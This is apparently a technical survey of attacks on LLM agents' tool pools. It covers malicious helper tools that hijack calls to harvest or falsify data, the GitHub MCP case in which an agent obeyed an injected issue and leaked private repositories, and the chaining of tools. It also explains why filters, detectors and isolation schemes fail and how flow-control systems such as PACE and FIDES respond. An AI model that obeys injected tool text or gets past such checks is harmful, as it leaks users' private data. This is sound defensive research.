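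The researchers built a scanner called Chord to measure how many real tools an attacker could target. Chord takes a legitimate tool, uses GPT-4o to write malicious companion tools for it, and tests them on a live agent. It does not search for existing malicious tools.

1. Chord writes five user requests that call for the honest tool.
2. It creates one malicious predecessor and one malicious successor.
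3. It runs each of them with the five requests and counts how often the agent calls it in the intended position.
4. If this happens in fewer than three rounds, Chord rewrites the description and tries again. It does this up to three times for a predecessor.
5. If a companion gets into the control flow, Chord tests whether it can harvest data and then whether it can pollute results, with five rounds for each test.

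The researchers collected 281 tools between October 2024 and March 2025, of which 166 came from LangChain and 115 from LlamaIndex. They tested the 66 that were fairly easy to set up, and left out those that required a paid account or a complicated environment such as an online shop. The version of the study presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026 reports these results:

| Successful attack | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | All 66 tools |
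|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 27 (73%) | 23 (79%) | 50 (76%) |
| Harvesting | 27 (73%) | 21 (72%) | 48 (73%) |
| Polluting | 22 (59%) | 23 (79%) | 45 (68%) |

All the percentages are shares of the tested tools. The paper's introduction describes the harvesting and polluting figures as shares of the hijacked tools, but those shares would be 96% and 90%.

A tool counted as vulnerable if it was hijacked in at least one of five rounds. If a malicious companion had a 10% chance of success in each round, it would meet that threshold 41% of the time, or 65% of the time over ten rounds across both positions. The low threshold doesn't explain most of the hijacking results, though. Among the hijacked tools, the median success rate for predecessors was 100% in both frameworks, and for successors it was 60% with LangChain and 80% with LlamaIndex.

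Predecessors hijacked more tools than successors did (47 versus 35). A likely reason is that the agent has to prepare an input before every call but can finish a task without checking the output. Polluting was less reliable than hijacking. It succeeded in at least 40% of rounds for half of the tools vulnerable to polluting.

The project's website gives results for individual tools, including eight finance tools that Li and colleagues attacked with a ticker helper. The agent called the helper in every round for seven of them and in four out of five rounds for the eighth. Harvesting succeeded in 50% to 100% of tests and polluting in 20% to 60%. The website lists 27 LlamaIndex tools that a predecessor hijacked, while the paper reports 22.

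The user's wording also affects how often the agent calls the helper. In a separate test of the Yahoo Finance news tool, the agent called the helper only about half the time because many of the generated requests already contained a ticker. When the requests named the company instead, the agent called it almost every time.

These results show that an attacker who gets a malicious tool into the pool can find many legitimate tools to attach it to. They don't establish that three quarters of all agent tools are vulnerable, because the 66 tools were not a random sample, and tools that need paid accounts or complex systems may behave differently. The tests also begin with the malicious tool already in the pool, so they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

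### Other models and other kinds of tool

The researchers tried the malicious LangChain tools on two more models. The table shows how often hijacking succeeded.

| Model | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 25.9% | 13.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are usually more vulnerable because they better understand how the two tools relate. The evidence is thin. Llama-4-Scout often failed because it made invalid calls or called both tools at once, which shows poor tool use rather than resistance to the attack. GPT-4o wrote the malicious tools, so their wording may have suited it best. Three models are also too few to establish a trend.

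None of the three is a current model. The best models of 2026 resist most poisoned definitions, but those attacks usually contain an instruction that looks out of place, whereas a ticker converter looks useful. The *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* results suggest that this difference matters, since GPT-5 ignored most instructions in tool results but usually supplied unnecessary information when a tool requested it. No published test appears to measure XTHP on the strongest models of late 2026.

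Outside replications add little so far. *We Faked a Tool*, an informal replication of Chord published online, reports success rates within the original paper's ranges but gives no figures. In its demonstration, the helper's description included an instruction to run the helper first. This is ordinary tool poisoning, so it doesn't test whether a helper that merely sounds useful would succeed.

According to the talk, MCP tools and skills are vulnerable too. A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads when a short description matches the task. This is plausible because agents also choose these by their descriptions, but Chord's measurements cover only LangChain and LlamaIndex tools. The developer behind the informal replication has adapted Chord for skills in *Chord_Skills*, whose documentation describes the method but gives no results. In that design, the agent selects only one skill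 per task, so a malicious skill has to replace the legitimate one and include the legitimate skill's work in its own instructions.

### Why four added defences made little difference

Li and colleagues added four existing defences to their test agent, one at a time, and attacked ten of the tools that Chord had already hijacked. The table gives success rates, rounded to whole percentages.

| Defence | Hijacking, before / after | Harvesting, before / after | Polluting, before / after |
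|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 / 73 | 49 / 46 | 18 / 41 |
| Tool filter | 67 / 57 | 51 / 61 | 13 / 43 |
| Spotlighting | 60 / 79 | 59 / 40 | 19 / 35 |
| Injection detector | 77 / 76 | 50 / 61 | 20 / 29 |
| AirGap | 66 / 74 | 55 / 44 | 11 / 47 |

In each cell, the first number is for a malicious tool that runs before the honest one, and the second is for one that runs after it. Each hijacking figure comes from at most 50 attempts, so a difference of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance. No defence reduced hijacking by that much. The defences may still have a modest benefit, but these results rule out anything close to full protection.

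The tool filter uses a language model to remove tools that the request doesn't need. Li and colleagues call it the most effective of the four, and it removed many malicious tools. But it sometimes removed the legitimate one too. When a user wanted stock prices, for example, it removed both the DuckDuckGo search tool and the malicious tool paired with it. The researchers also got past the filter by rewording the malicious tools' descriptions.

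Spotlighting puts markers around each tool's output so that the model treats it as data and ignores any instructions inside. The injection detector is a smaller model that looks for such instructions. Both defend against injected instructions, but a false ticker or an inflated price contains none. The detector classified most of the polluting tools' outputs as safe. The few it flagged contained unusual characters, which it mistook for an attack.

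AirGap, based on an earlier system called AirGapAgent, removes data from a tool call if the user's request doesn't justify sending it. This is closer to what is needed to prevent harvesting, but the malicious tools requested data related to the task, so AirGap classified their calls as necessary. A location checker, for example, has an apparent reason to receive a location.

### IsolateGPT and ACE

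The researchers also tested two systems that change how the whole agent works. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) runs each tool (called an app) in a separate environment with its own language model. A central hub plans the task and, with the user's permission, passes messages between the apps. This added less than 30% to the running time for about three quarters of the test requests.

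Isolation stops a malicious app from reading another app's memory, but an XTHP tool doesn't need that access. In a test with two ride-fare apps, Li and colleagues added a tool that claimed to include tax and tips in one app's fare. The hub's planner, which used GPT-4o, placed the tool right after that app in all ten runs. The hub, following its own plan, would then send the fare to the malicious tool.

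The user can refuse permission, but a request to pass a fare to a fare calculator looks reasonable. Li and colleagues also argue that people tire of such requests and stop reading them carefully. The researchers did not test how many users would approve the fare request, so their experiment shows a weakness in the planner but doesn't measure how well the permission step works.

In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) had already found other attacks on IsolateGPT. In one, a malicious app's description caused the planner to leave out a competing app. In another, a malicious app's output made the hub report a false fare for a competitor. Their system, also called ACE, plans the task before it looks at any app.

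1. A planner reads only the user's request and writes a short program with placeholders, such as "load document" and "summarise text".
2. A second planner matches each placeholder with an installed app and checks the plan against rules about where data may go.
3. The system runs each app in a container and treats its output strictly as data of the declared type. No language model reads the output to decide what happens next.

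ACE prevented every attack in 1,054 test cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an app's output contains malicious instructions. The best combination of models completed 75.2% of the ordinary tasks. In most of the failures, the second planner did not match a placeholder to the right app.

XTHP exploits the step in which ACE matches a placeholder in its plan to a real tool. Li and colleagues gave ACE a malicious fare-lookup tool alongside the genuine one, and ACE always chose the malicious tool because its description was closer to the placeholder. The plan was sound, and the malicious tool returned the expected kind of data.

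This test replaced the honest tool rather than inserting an extra step beside it, so it resembles ToolHijacker more than the ticker example. ACE's fixed plan should stop a tool from adding a step. But if the first planner includes a "convert company name to ticker" step, the system needs a tool for it and may choose a malicious one.

Both systems can block an action that is clearly outside the task, but they have trouble with XTHP because every step appears to be part of the task. For example, the user wants news, the news tool needs a ticker, and the helper supplies one.

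### Vetting tools and checking each call

Li and colleagues think it is hard to detect all malicious helpers because their claimed functions are useful. They suggest looking for leaked data and wrong behaviour instead of the helpers themselves. This could catch a ticker converter that asks for the user's medical history, but it is less useful against a tool that collects or falsifies data closely related to the task. Li and colleagues also say that agent frameworks need an automatic vetting process for their tool collections.

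Vetting could include checking whether a tool's code does what its description says. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found mismatches in 9.93% of tools, and 775 of 2,214 servers (35%) had at least one. A registry that rejected every server with a mismatch would exclude about a third of them, many probably for careless documentation. The check could also miss XTHP entirely. For example, the ticker helper's installed code may only send the company's name to a remote server, as the description implies, while the server decides which ticker to return.

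*We Faked a Tool* recommends that registries sign tools. However, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that a signed tool can still behave badly.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) combines vetting before admission with a second check that authorises each call in the context of the task. For the ticker helper, a rule in the second check could allow a company name and block everything else. Somebody would have to write that rule, or a program would have to infer it correctly.

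Tool-Guard, a defence from *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), also checks each call. It is designed to stop a related attack, in which one tool's description makes the agent misuse another tool. For example, a backup tool's description could lead the agent to email account details to an attacker, even if the agent never calls the backup tool.

1. Before a call runs, one check asks whether it fits the user's request and the steps so far.
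2. A second check asks whether the arguments come from the request or from earlier results.
3. If either check fails, Tool-Guard blocks the call and moves the chosen tool to a separate list.
4. The model then plans the step once with each list, so that descriptions in one list can't influence calls to tools in the other.

With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard reduced the attack's success rate from 10.31% to 0%. The strongest attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.06% of the time, compared with 15.45% without the defence. With the defence, tasks used about 1.5 times as many tokens and took about 3.7 times as long. When Shi, Wang and colleagues kept the checks but removed the separate lists, attacks still rarely succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks (55.67% instead of 72.16%, both with GPT-4o).

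The researchers did not test Tool-Guard on XTHP, and the ticker example suggests that it might not help much. Converting a company name fits the request. The second check would accept the user's net worth because it comes from the request, and the false ticker because it comes from an earlier tool result. One advantage of Tool-Guard is that its checks don't read the tool descriptions. Without the helper's explanation, a checker might flag a ticker converter that takes the user's net worth as input.

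### Removing the need for a helper

Developers can remove some of the reasons an agent calls a helper tool. If the news tool accepts company names and looks up the tickers in its own code, the agent doesn't need a helper to find them. If the YouTube tool has separate fields for the search terms and the number of results, the model doesn't have to build a specially formatted string. The host can check JSON and web addresses itself with ordinary code. When a separate converter is necessary, the organisation can provide a reviewed one and keep other converters out of the agent's tool pool.

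A reviewer can also check which arguments a helper tool requests. A tool that converts company names to tickers needs only the company name, so a request for the user's net worth is a good reason to reject the tool. This check limits how much user data the tool can harvest, but the tool still receives the name of a company that interests the user and can still return a false ticker.

To catch a false ticker, the news tool can return the company's full name with its headlines. The host can then compare that name with the one in the user's request and stop the task if they differ. This works only if the name comes from a source that the helper can't change, so the host has to compare the names before a successor can alter the news tool's result. No published study appears to have tested these measures against XTHP, and they don't cover every claim a helper can make. For example, a helper can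 still claim to handle errors, which is a plausible reason for the agent to call it.

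## Unsafe combinations of legitimate tools

An XTHP attack requires a malicious tool in the pool, but three legitimate tools can leak the same data if an outsider can write text that one of them reads.

Suppose an agent has the stock-news tool, a tool that reads the user's files and a tool that sends email. Every morning the user asks it to look up the shares in `portfolio.csv`, check the news about them and email the user a summary. The task needs all three tools, and each works as its definition describes. One morning a headline includes an instruction to email the portfolio to another address.

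```text
stranger's headline --> get_stock_news --+

+--> model's context --[CUT]--> send_email --> stranger
portfolio.csv --------> read_file -------+
```

Removing any of the tools would stop the leak, but also the morning summary. Blocking file access after the agent reads the news fails if the agent has already opened the portfolio. The best time to intervene is just before the email is sent, because the host can then see the recipient. It can allow the summary to the user and block messages to anyone else.

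In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls this combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Two tools can be enough to create it. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a Snyk Labs case in which one server fetched web pages and another converted files to Markdown. A hidden instruction on a web page made the agent read a local file with the converter and send the contents out through the page-fetching server.

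*Parasites in the Toolchain* reports that 1,062 of 12,230 tools (8.7%) could do at least one of the three things an attacker needs. The count includes only tools that were classified as risky and then confirmed by running them. Most could do only one of the three, so an attacker usually has to combine several tools.

### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated such a leak with GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up a test account with a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue (a bug report or comment) on a public repository, so they posted one containing instructions for an agent.

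1. The user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the public repository's open issues.
2. The agent read the malicious issue.
3. It followed the instructions and read the private repositories.
4. It put what it had found into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The leaked details included the names of private projects, the account owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. No tool was malicious, and Invariant Labs stressed that the server's code had no flaw for GitHub to patch. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but the researchers noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking individual calls.

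Invariant Labs proposed a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Once the agent has opened the public repository, it can't open a private one, so the leak stops at step 3. The rule is easy to check, but it prevents legitimate work across two repositories and doesn't cover other ways of sending data out, such as email.

In August 2025, GitHub added a scan that blocks secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls involving public repositories (GitHub, 2025). This protects credentials, which have recognisable formats, but a scan of this kind would probably miss other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

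### Direct and indirect dependencies

Tools depend on one another's data in two ways. In a direct dependency, one tool's output becomes another's input, as when a search tool returns a web address and a download tool opens it. In an indirect dependency, one tool saves data somewhere, such as a file, a database, a search index or the agent's long-term memory, and another tool uses it later.

Indirect dependencies are harder to see because no call passes the data straight from one tool to the next. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with two tools. One runs commands but rejects dangerous ones by checking the command's text, and the other writes files. The second tool can save a script that contains a forbidden command, and the first will run that script because it doesn't check the script's contents. Each tool's code looks reasonable, and neither calls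 the other, so ordinary code analysis finds no connection between them. If the data is stored in the agent's memory instead of a file, the two steps can be weeks apart.

### How ChainFuzzer finds unsafe chains

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches an agent for chains of tool calls leading from untrusted input to a sensitive action, then tries to exploit them.

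1. ChainFuzzer scans each tool's code for sensitive actions, such as running a command or querying a database. It keeps a tool only if the tool's input can reach that action.
2. From each of these tools, it works backwards through direct and indirect dependencies to find tools that could supply the input. A language model then discards chains that no realistic task would use.
3. It writes a request that should make the agent run the chain. If the agent does something else, ChainFuzzer compares the record of calls with the intended chain and corrects the request, until the agent follows the chain five times in a row.
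4. It inserts a test attack into the user's request or into outside content. If the model refuses, it tries altered versions. A flaw counts only if the record or the tool's behaviour shows that the attack reached the sensitive action.

The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agent applications and frameworks, including OpenClaw, AutoGPT, LangChain and LlamaIndex, all running GPT-5.1. Together these had 998 tools, of which 199 could perform a sensitive action on input from outside. ChainFuzzer found 2,388 possible chains, wrote reliable requests for 2,213 of them and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 applications. Of the 365 flaws, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool.

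| Sensitive action | Flaws triggered by the user's input | Flaws triggered by outside content |
|---|---|---|
| Running a command | 82 | 39 |
| Running code | 53 | 26 |
| Contacting a network address | 44 | 53 |
| Querying a database | 29 | 16 |
| Filling in a template | 17 | 6 |
| Total | 225 | 140 |

The 225 flaws in the middle column matter most when a company runs the agent as a service for people it doesn't trust, since on a personal laptop the user could usually run the command anyway. The 140 flaws in the last column matter in both settings because the attacker is a stranger whose text the agent reads.

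ChainFuzzer's requests state the steps of the chain, so the results show that the tools allow these flows, but not how often an ordinary request would lead to one. The model's refusals gave some protection. In a sample of 100 confirmed flaws, the original attack text worked in 18.2% of trials, and altered versions worked in 88.6%.

Each of the 365 flaws ends in one of the 199 sensitive tools, so repairing one tool may fix several flaws. Wu, Nan and colleagues recommend replacing free-form inputs in these tools. For example, a tool that runs any command could instead accept only a fixed command with checked arguments. A full analysis averaged 3.4 hours and 6 million tokens per application, which makes it practical to repeat before each major release.

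### Analysing flows across many servers

Zha and colleagues applied a similar idea to 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. Their program, SCAN-MCP, lists each tool's inputs and the sensitive actions it can perform, then draws a graph in which an arrow from tool A to tool B means that A could supply B with data or make B's action possible. It reports paths of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in a sensitive action.

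SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 involved a chain of tools. The researchers checked the reports for a sample of 100 servers by hand and confirmed 19 of 20 chains, spread over nine servers. When they tried the last tool in each confirmed chain alone, the harmful effect never occurred, so testing tools one at a time would have missed all 19.

The program also misses real chains. With its filters switched off, it reported 96 chains in the same sample, of which the researchers confirmed 27, eight more than before. More importantly, it examines each server separately, so it would not connect a stock-news server to an email server from another publisher. To find such chains, an organisation has to run this kind of analysis on its complete pool of tools.

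Flow analysis finds the paths data could take between tools, and for many useful agents these include the dangerous path. The morning summary needs a path from the news and the portfolio to the email tool, so the host has to decide during the task which data may take it.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before each tool call. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label can list who may read the data.

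When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result is trusted only if every piece is trusted, and its permitted readers are those allowed to read every piece. If R(x) is the set of permitted readers of x, then

R(x₁ combined with x₂) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂)

and, under the rule that *Flowsh* (2026) gives for confidentiality, the host allows a message m only if

recipients(m) ⊆ R(m)

Suppose the user and a financial adviser may read the portfolio, and anybody may read the headlines. Only the user and the adviser may then read the summary. The host allows emailing the summary to either of them and blocks sending it to a stranger, regardless of any instructions in the headline.

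A matching integrity rule blocks actions influenced by untrusted text. Applied strictly, it would also block the user's own summary, because the agent has read headlines written by strangers. *Flowsh* describes a looser policy that requires only one of the two rules to hold. The agent may then send the summary to its permitted readers even after reading untrusted text. It may also send the portfolio to a new accountant at the user's request, as long as nothing untrusted has influenced the agent.

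FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) developed at Microsoft, uses both kinds of label. According to *SPA* (2026), it combines the labels of everything the model has seen into one pair and checks each call against that pair and the labels of the arguments. FIDES can also hide untrusted text from the model that plans the task, which keeps the context trusted. This works well when the agent only has to pass the text on, but if the planning model must read the headlines to decide what to do next, the context becomes untrusted.

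Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that developers can now use FIDES in the company's Agent Framework, where labels pass through tool calls automatically. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) objects that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, which an attacker can confuse, but Costa and colleagues describe the enforcement as deterministic. Both sides want the final check to run in code that the model can't influence.

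### Permissions and approvals for one task

In addition to the limits that labels place on data, permissions can limit the agent's actions. The morning task needs permission to read one file, fetch news and email one person. If the host derives these permissions from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, nothing in a headline can add to them.

Permissions can also apply to a single argument. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of an agent paying an invoice. The amount is untrusted because it comes from the invoice, but the payment rule accepts it up to a cap. The recipient must come from a trusted source. A forged invoice can then make the agent pay a wrong amount within the cap, but it can't redirect the money.

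A person should also check irreversible actions, such as sending, publishing, paying and deleting. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes agent software in which the model proposes actions, the host decides which to authorise, and the software asks for confirmation before irreversible ones. The paper claims no formal guarantees. Confirmation gives no protection once a user has chosen "Always Allow". When a sequence of tool calls would send data out, *MCP-38* recommends asking the user to approve the entire sequence. A request to publish text taken from a private repository gives the user more information than a request to create a pull request.

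### How PACE works

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that combines data tracking with permissions for one task and handles each tool call in four phases.

1. **Propose.** PACE freezes the call's arguments so that they can't change during the check. It adds the call to a graph that records where each piece of data came from, and lists the call's effects, such as "send an email to this address".
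2. **Cut and certify.** A path check looks for a route from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect and proposes a way to cut it. A separate effect check compares the listed effects with permissions derived from the user's request.
3. **Enforce.** PACE allows, changes or blocks the call.
4. **Finalise.** It records the result and its origin for use in later checks.

The path check chooses the cheapest cut. If A* is the set of arguments that untrusted or protected data can reach, and each possible action has a cost c set in advance, the cost of the cut is

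min{ c(block the call), Σ c(remove a) over all a in A* }

If A* is empty, there is nothing to cut. In practice, PACE nearly always proposes blocking the call, because removing an argument is safe only if the model would have made the same call without it.

In the morning example, the path check would block every email because headlines and portfolio data flow into all of them. The effect check then restores the email to the user because the request covers it. An email to a stranger fails both checks.

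Restoring a blocked call makes PACE useful but weakens its guarantee. Li, Wang and colleagues prove that a strict version keeps the cut in place, but all their experiments used a version that can restore blocked calls. In that version, data may still flow along the route that the path check marked to be cut, and the user relies on the permissions being right.

### What PACE achieved and what it cost

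The researchers tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. The table gives the results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, travel and banking tasks, for whichever type of attack worked best.

| Model | Attack success, without / with PACE | Tasks completed, without / with PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 0% | 62.6% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 5.1% | 75.7% / 75.3% |
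| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% / 8.1% | 73.8% / 72.1% |

Across all eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. It reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 2.92 percentage points. Attack success rates without a defence were surprisingly high for 2026 models, since the strongest ones resisted most attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The test setup may have favoured the attacker, which would make PACE's improvement look larger than it would be in ordinary use.

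A second experiment switched the parts of PACE on and off, using Qwen and a smaller set of 1,167 cases. AgentDyn is a benchmark of tasks in changing environments.

| Parts switched on | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% | 36.7% |
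| Complete PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 33.3% |

The path check alone stopped the attacks, but only by blocking nearly everything. On AgentDyn, it proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls (88%). Permissions derived from the request gave the same protection on AgentDojo and still allowed most of the work. The complete system still halved the number of completed tasks on AgentDyn, so the loss of at most three points on the full benchmarks doesn't hold for every mix of tasks.

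Li, Wang and colleagues also ran an automated search for attacks that could get past PACE. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE, though with so few cases the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%. They chose only attacks whose goals lay outside the task's permissions. Of the 629 pairs of user task and attack in AgentDojo, about 40% passed the authority check. The search didn't test cases where an attacker might misuse a permission the task needs, such as permission to send money when the user has asked the agent to do so.

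### PACE and FIDES compared

FIDES checks whether the labels permit a call, and PACE also checks whether the user's request covers it. Once an agent has read outside text, FIDES has to hide the text from the planning model or treat later actions as untrusted, while PACE can still allow an action that the request clearly authorised. But PACE depends more on translating the request into permissions correctly.

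Li, Wang and colleagues tested FIDES and PACE on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the more successful of two attack types worked 4.8% of the time with no defence, 23.8% with FIDES and never with PACE. The agent completed 86.9% of its tasks with no defence, 59.5% with FIDES and 95.2% with PACE. These figures are weak evidence against FIDES. The researchers had to adapt it to WASP, and the adaptation may have caused problems, since a defence that only blocks calls should not make attacks five times as successful.

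### Where labels and specifications fail

Every system of this kind depends on accurate tool specifications. If the specification for a search tool omits the fact that the tool sends each query to an outside company, the host will allow private text in the query. PACE refuses calls to tools with no specification, but Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect a hidden read or a secondary call inside a tool that has a specification.

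Labels are also hard to apply to a model's output, because any text in its context may have influenced any word it writes. PACE looks for protected values in a call, including copies in several common encodings, but it misses a paraphrase or a translation. It can also mistake a short harmless value for a protected one.

The cautious alternative is to give every output the labels of everything the model has read. Labels then accumulate until they block ordinary work, a problem known as label creep. If an agent reads a private file in the third of 20 calls, that call and the 17 after it carry the private label, including calls unrelated to the file.

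*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with more than 9,000 artificial tasks. It measured the share of calls that carried a sensitive label, as a stand-in for lost work. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents consistently reduced this share, as did dividing the work among more agents. But adding agents also created more connections to monitor, and no arrangement removed the problem. The simulation involved no language models, so it shows how labels spread under fixed rules but not how many real tasks would fail.

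Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected an output and drop the other labels. *Sightline* (2026) does this, and in its test a strict integrity rule still blocked all 34 attack calls. It kept the labels for almost all the flows involved in attacks but lost a few. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests letting a person authorise exceptions and giving narrower labels to material with a verified source, such as signed documentation. Each of these methods recovers useful work at some risk that a label disappears when it shouldn't.

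### Rules for groups of tools

In a large pool of tools, reviewing every pair or writing a rule for each one is impractical. If an administrator groups tools by what they read, change and send, a handful of rules is enough.

| What the tool does | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reads outside text | Stock news, public GitHub issues | Mark the result as untrusted |
| Reads private data | Files, private repositories | Attach the list of permitted readers |
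| Changes stored data | Writing a file, updating a database | Keep the labels with the stored data, and ask before deleting anything |
| Sends data out | Email, public pull requests | Allow only permitted readers, unless the user approves |
| Runs commands or code | A terminal | Refuse commands that contain untrusted text |

An administrator who adds the 101st tool has to classify it but doesn't have to change the rules. The third rule also covers indirect dependencies, because a file created from a stranger's text stays untrusted when another tool opens it later.

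Many tools belong to more than one group. A tool that fetches web pages reads outside text and also sends data out, because the address it requests can contain private information. Grouping tools by server would be too coarse, because GitHub's server can read strangers' comments, read private code and publish the result. Even a single tool may return public text from one repository and private text from another, so the host has to check each call's arguments as well as the tool's name.

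The groups are also coarser than some organisations need. For example, a payroll tool has to send salaries to the bank and nobody else, so it needs its own rule. A few such exceptions are manageable if each has an owner and a reason.

A wrong classification undermines every rule that relies on it, so the reviewer should classify each tool from its code or from test runs, and do so again when the tool changes. Software can prepare a first draft. When Zha and colleagues manually checked SCAN-MCP's output, 96% of the inputs and sensitive actions it listed were correct, but they did not measure how many it had missed. The host should treat an unclassified tool as belonging to every group.
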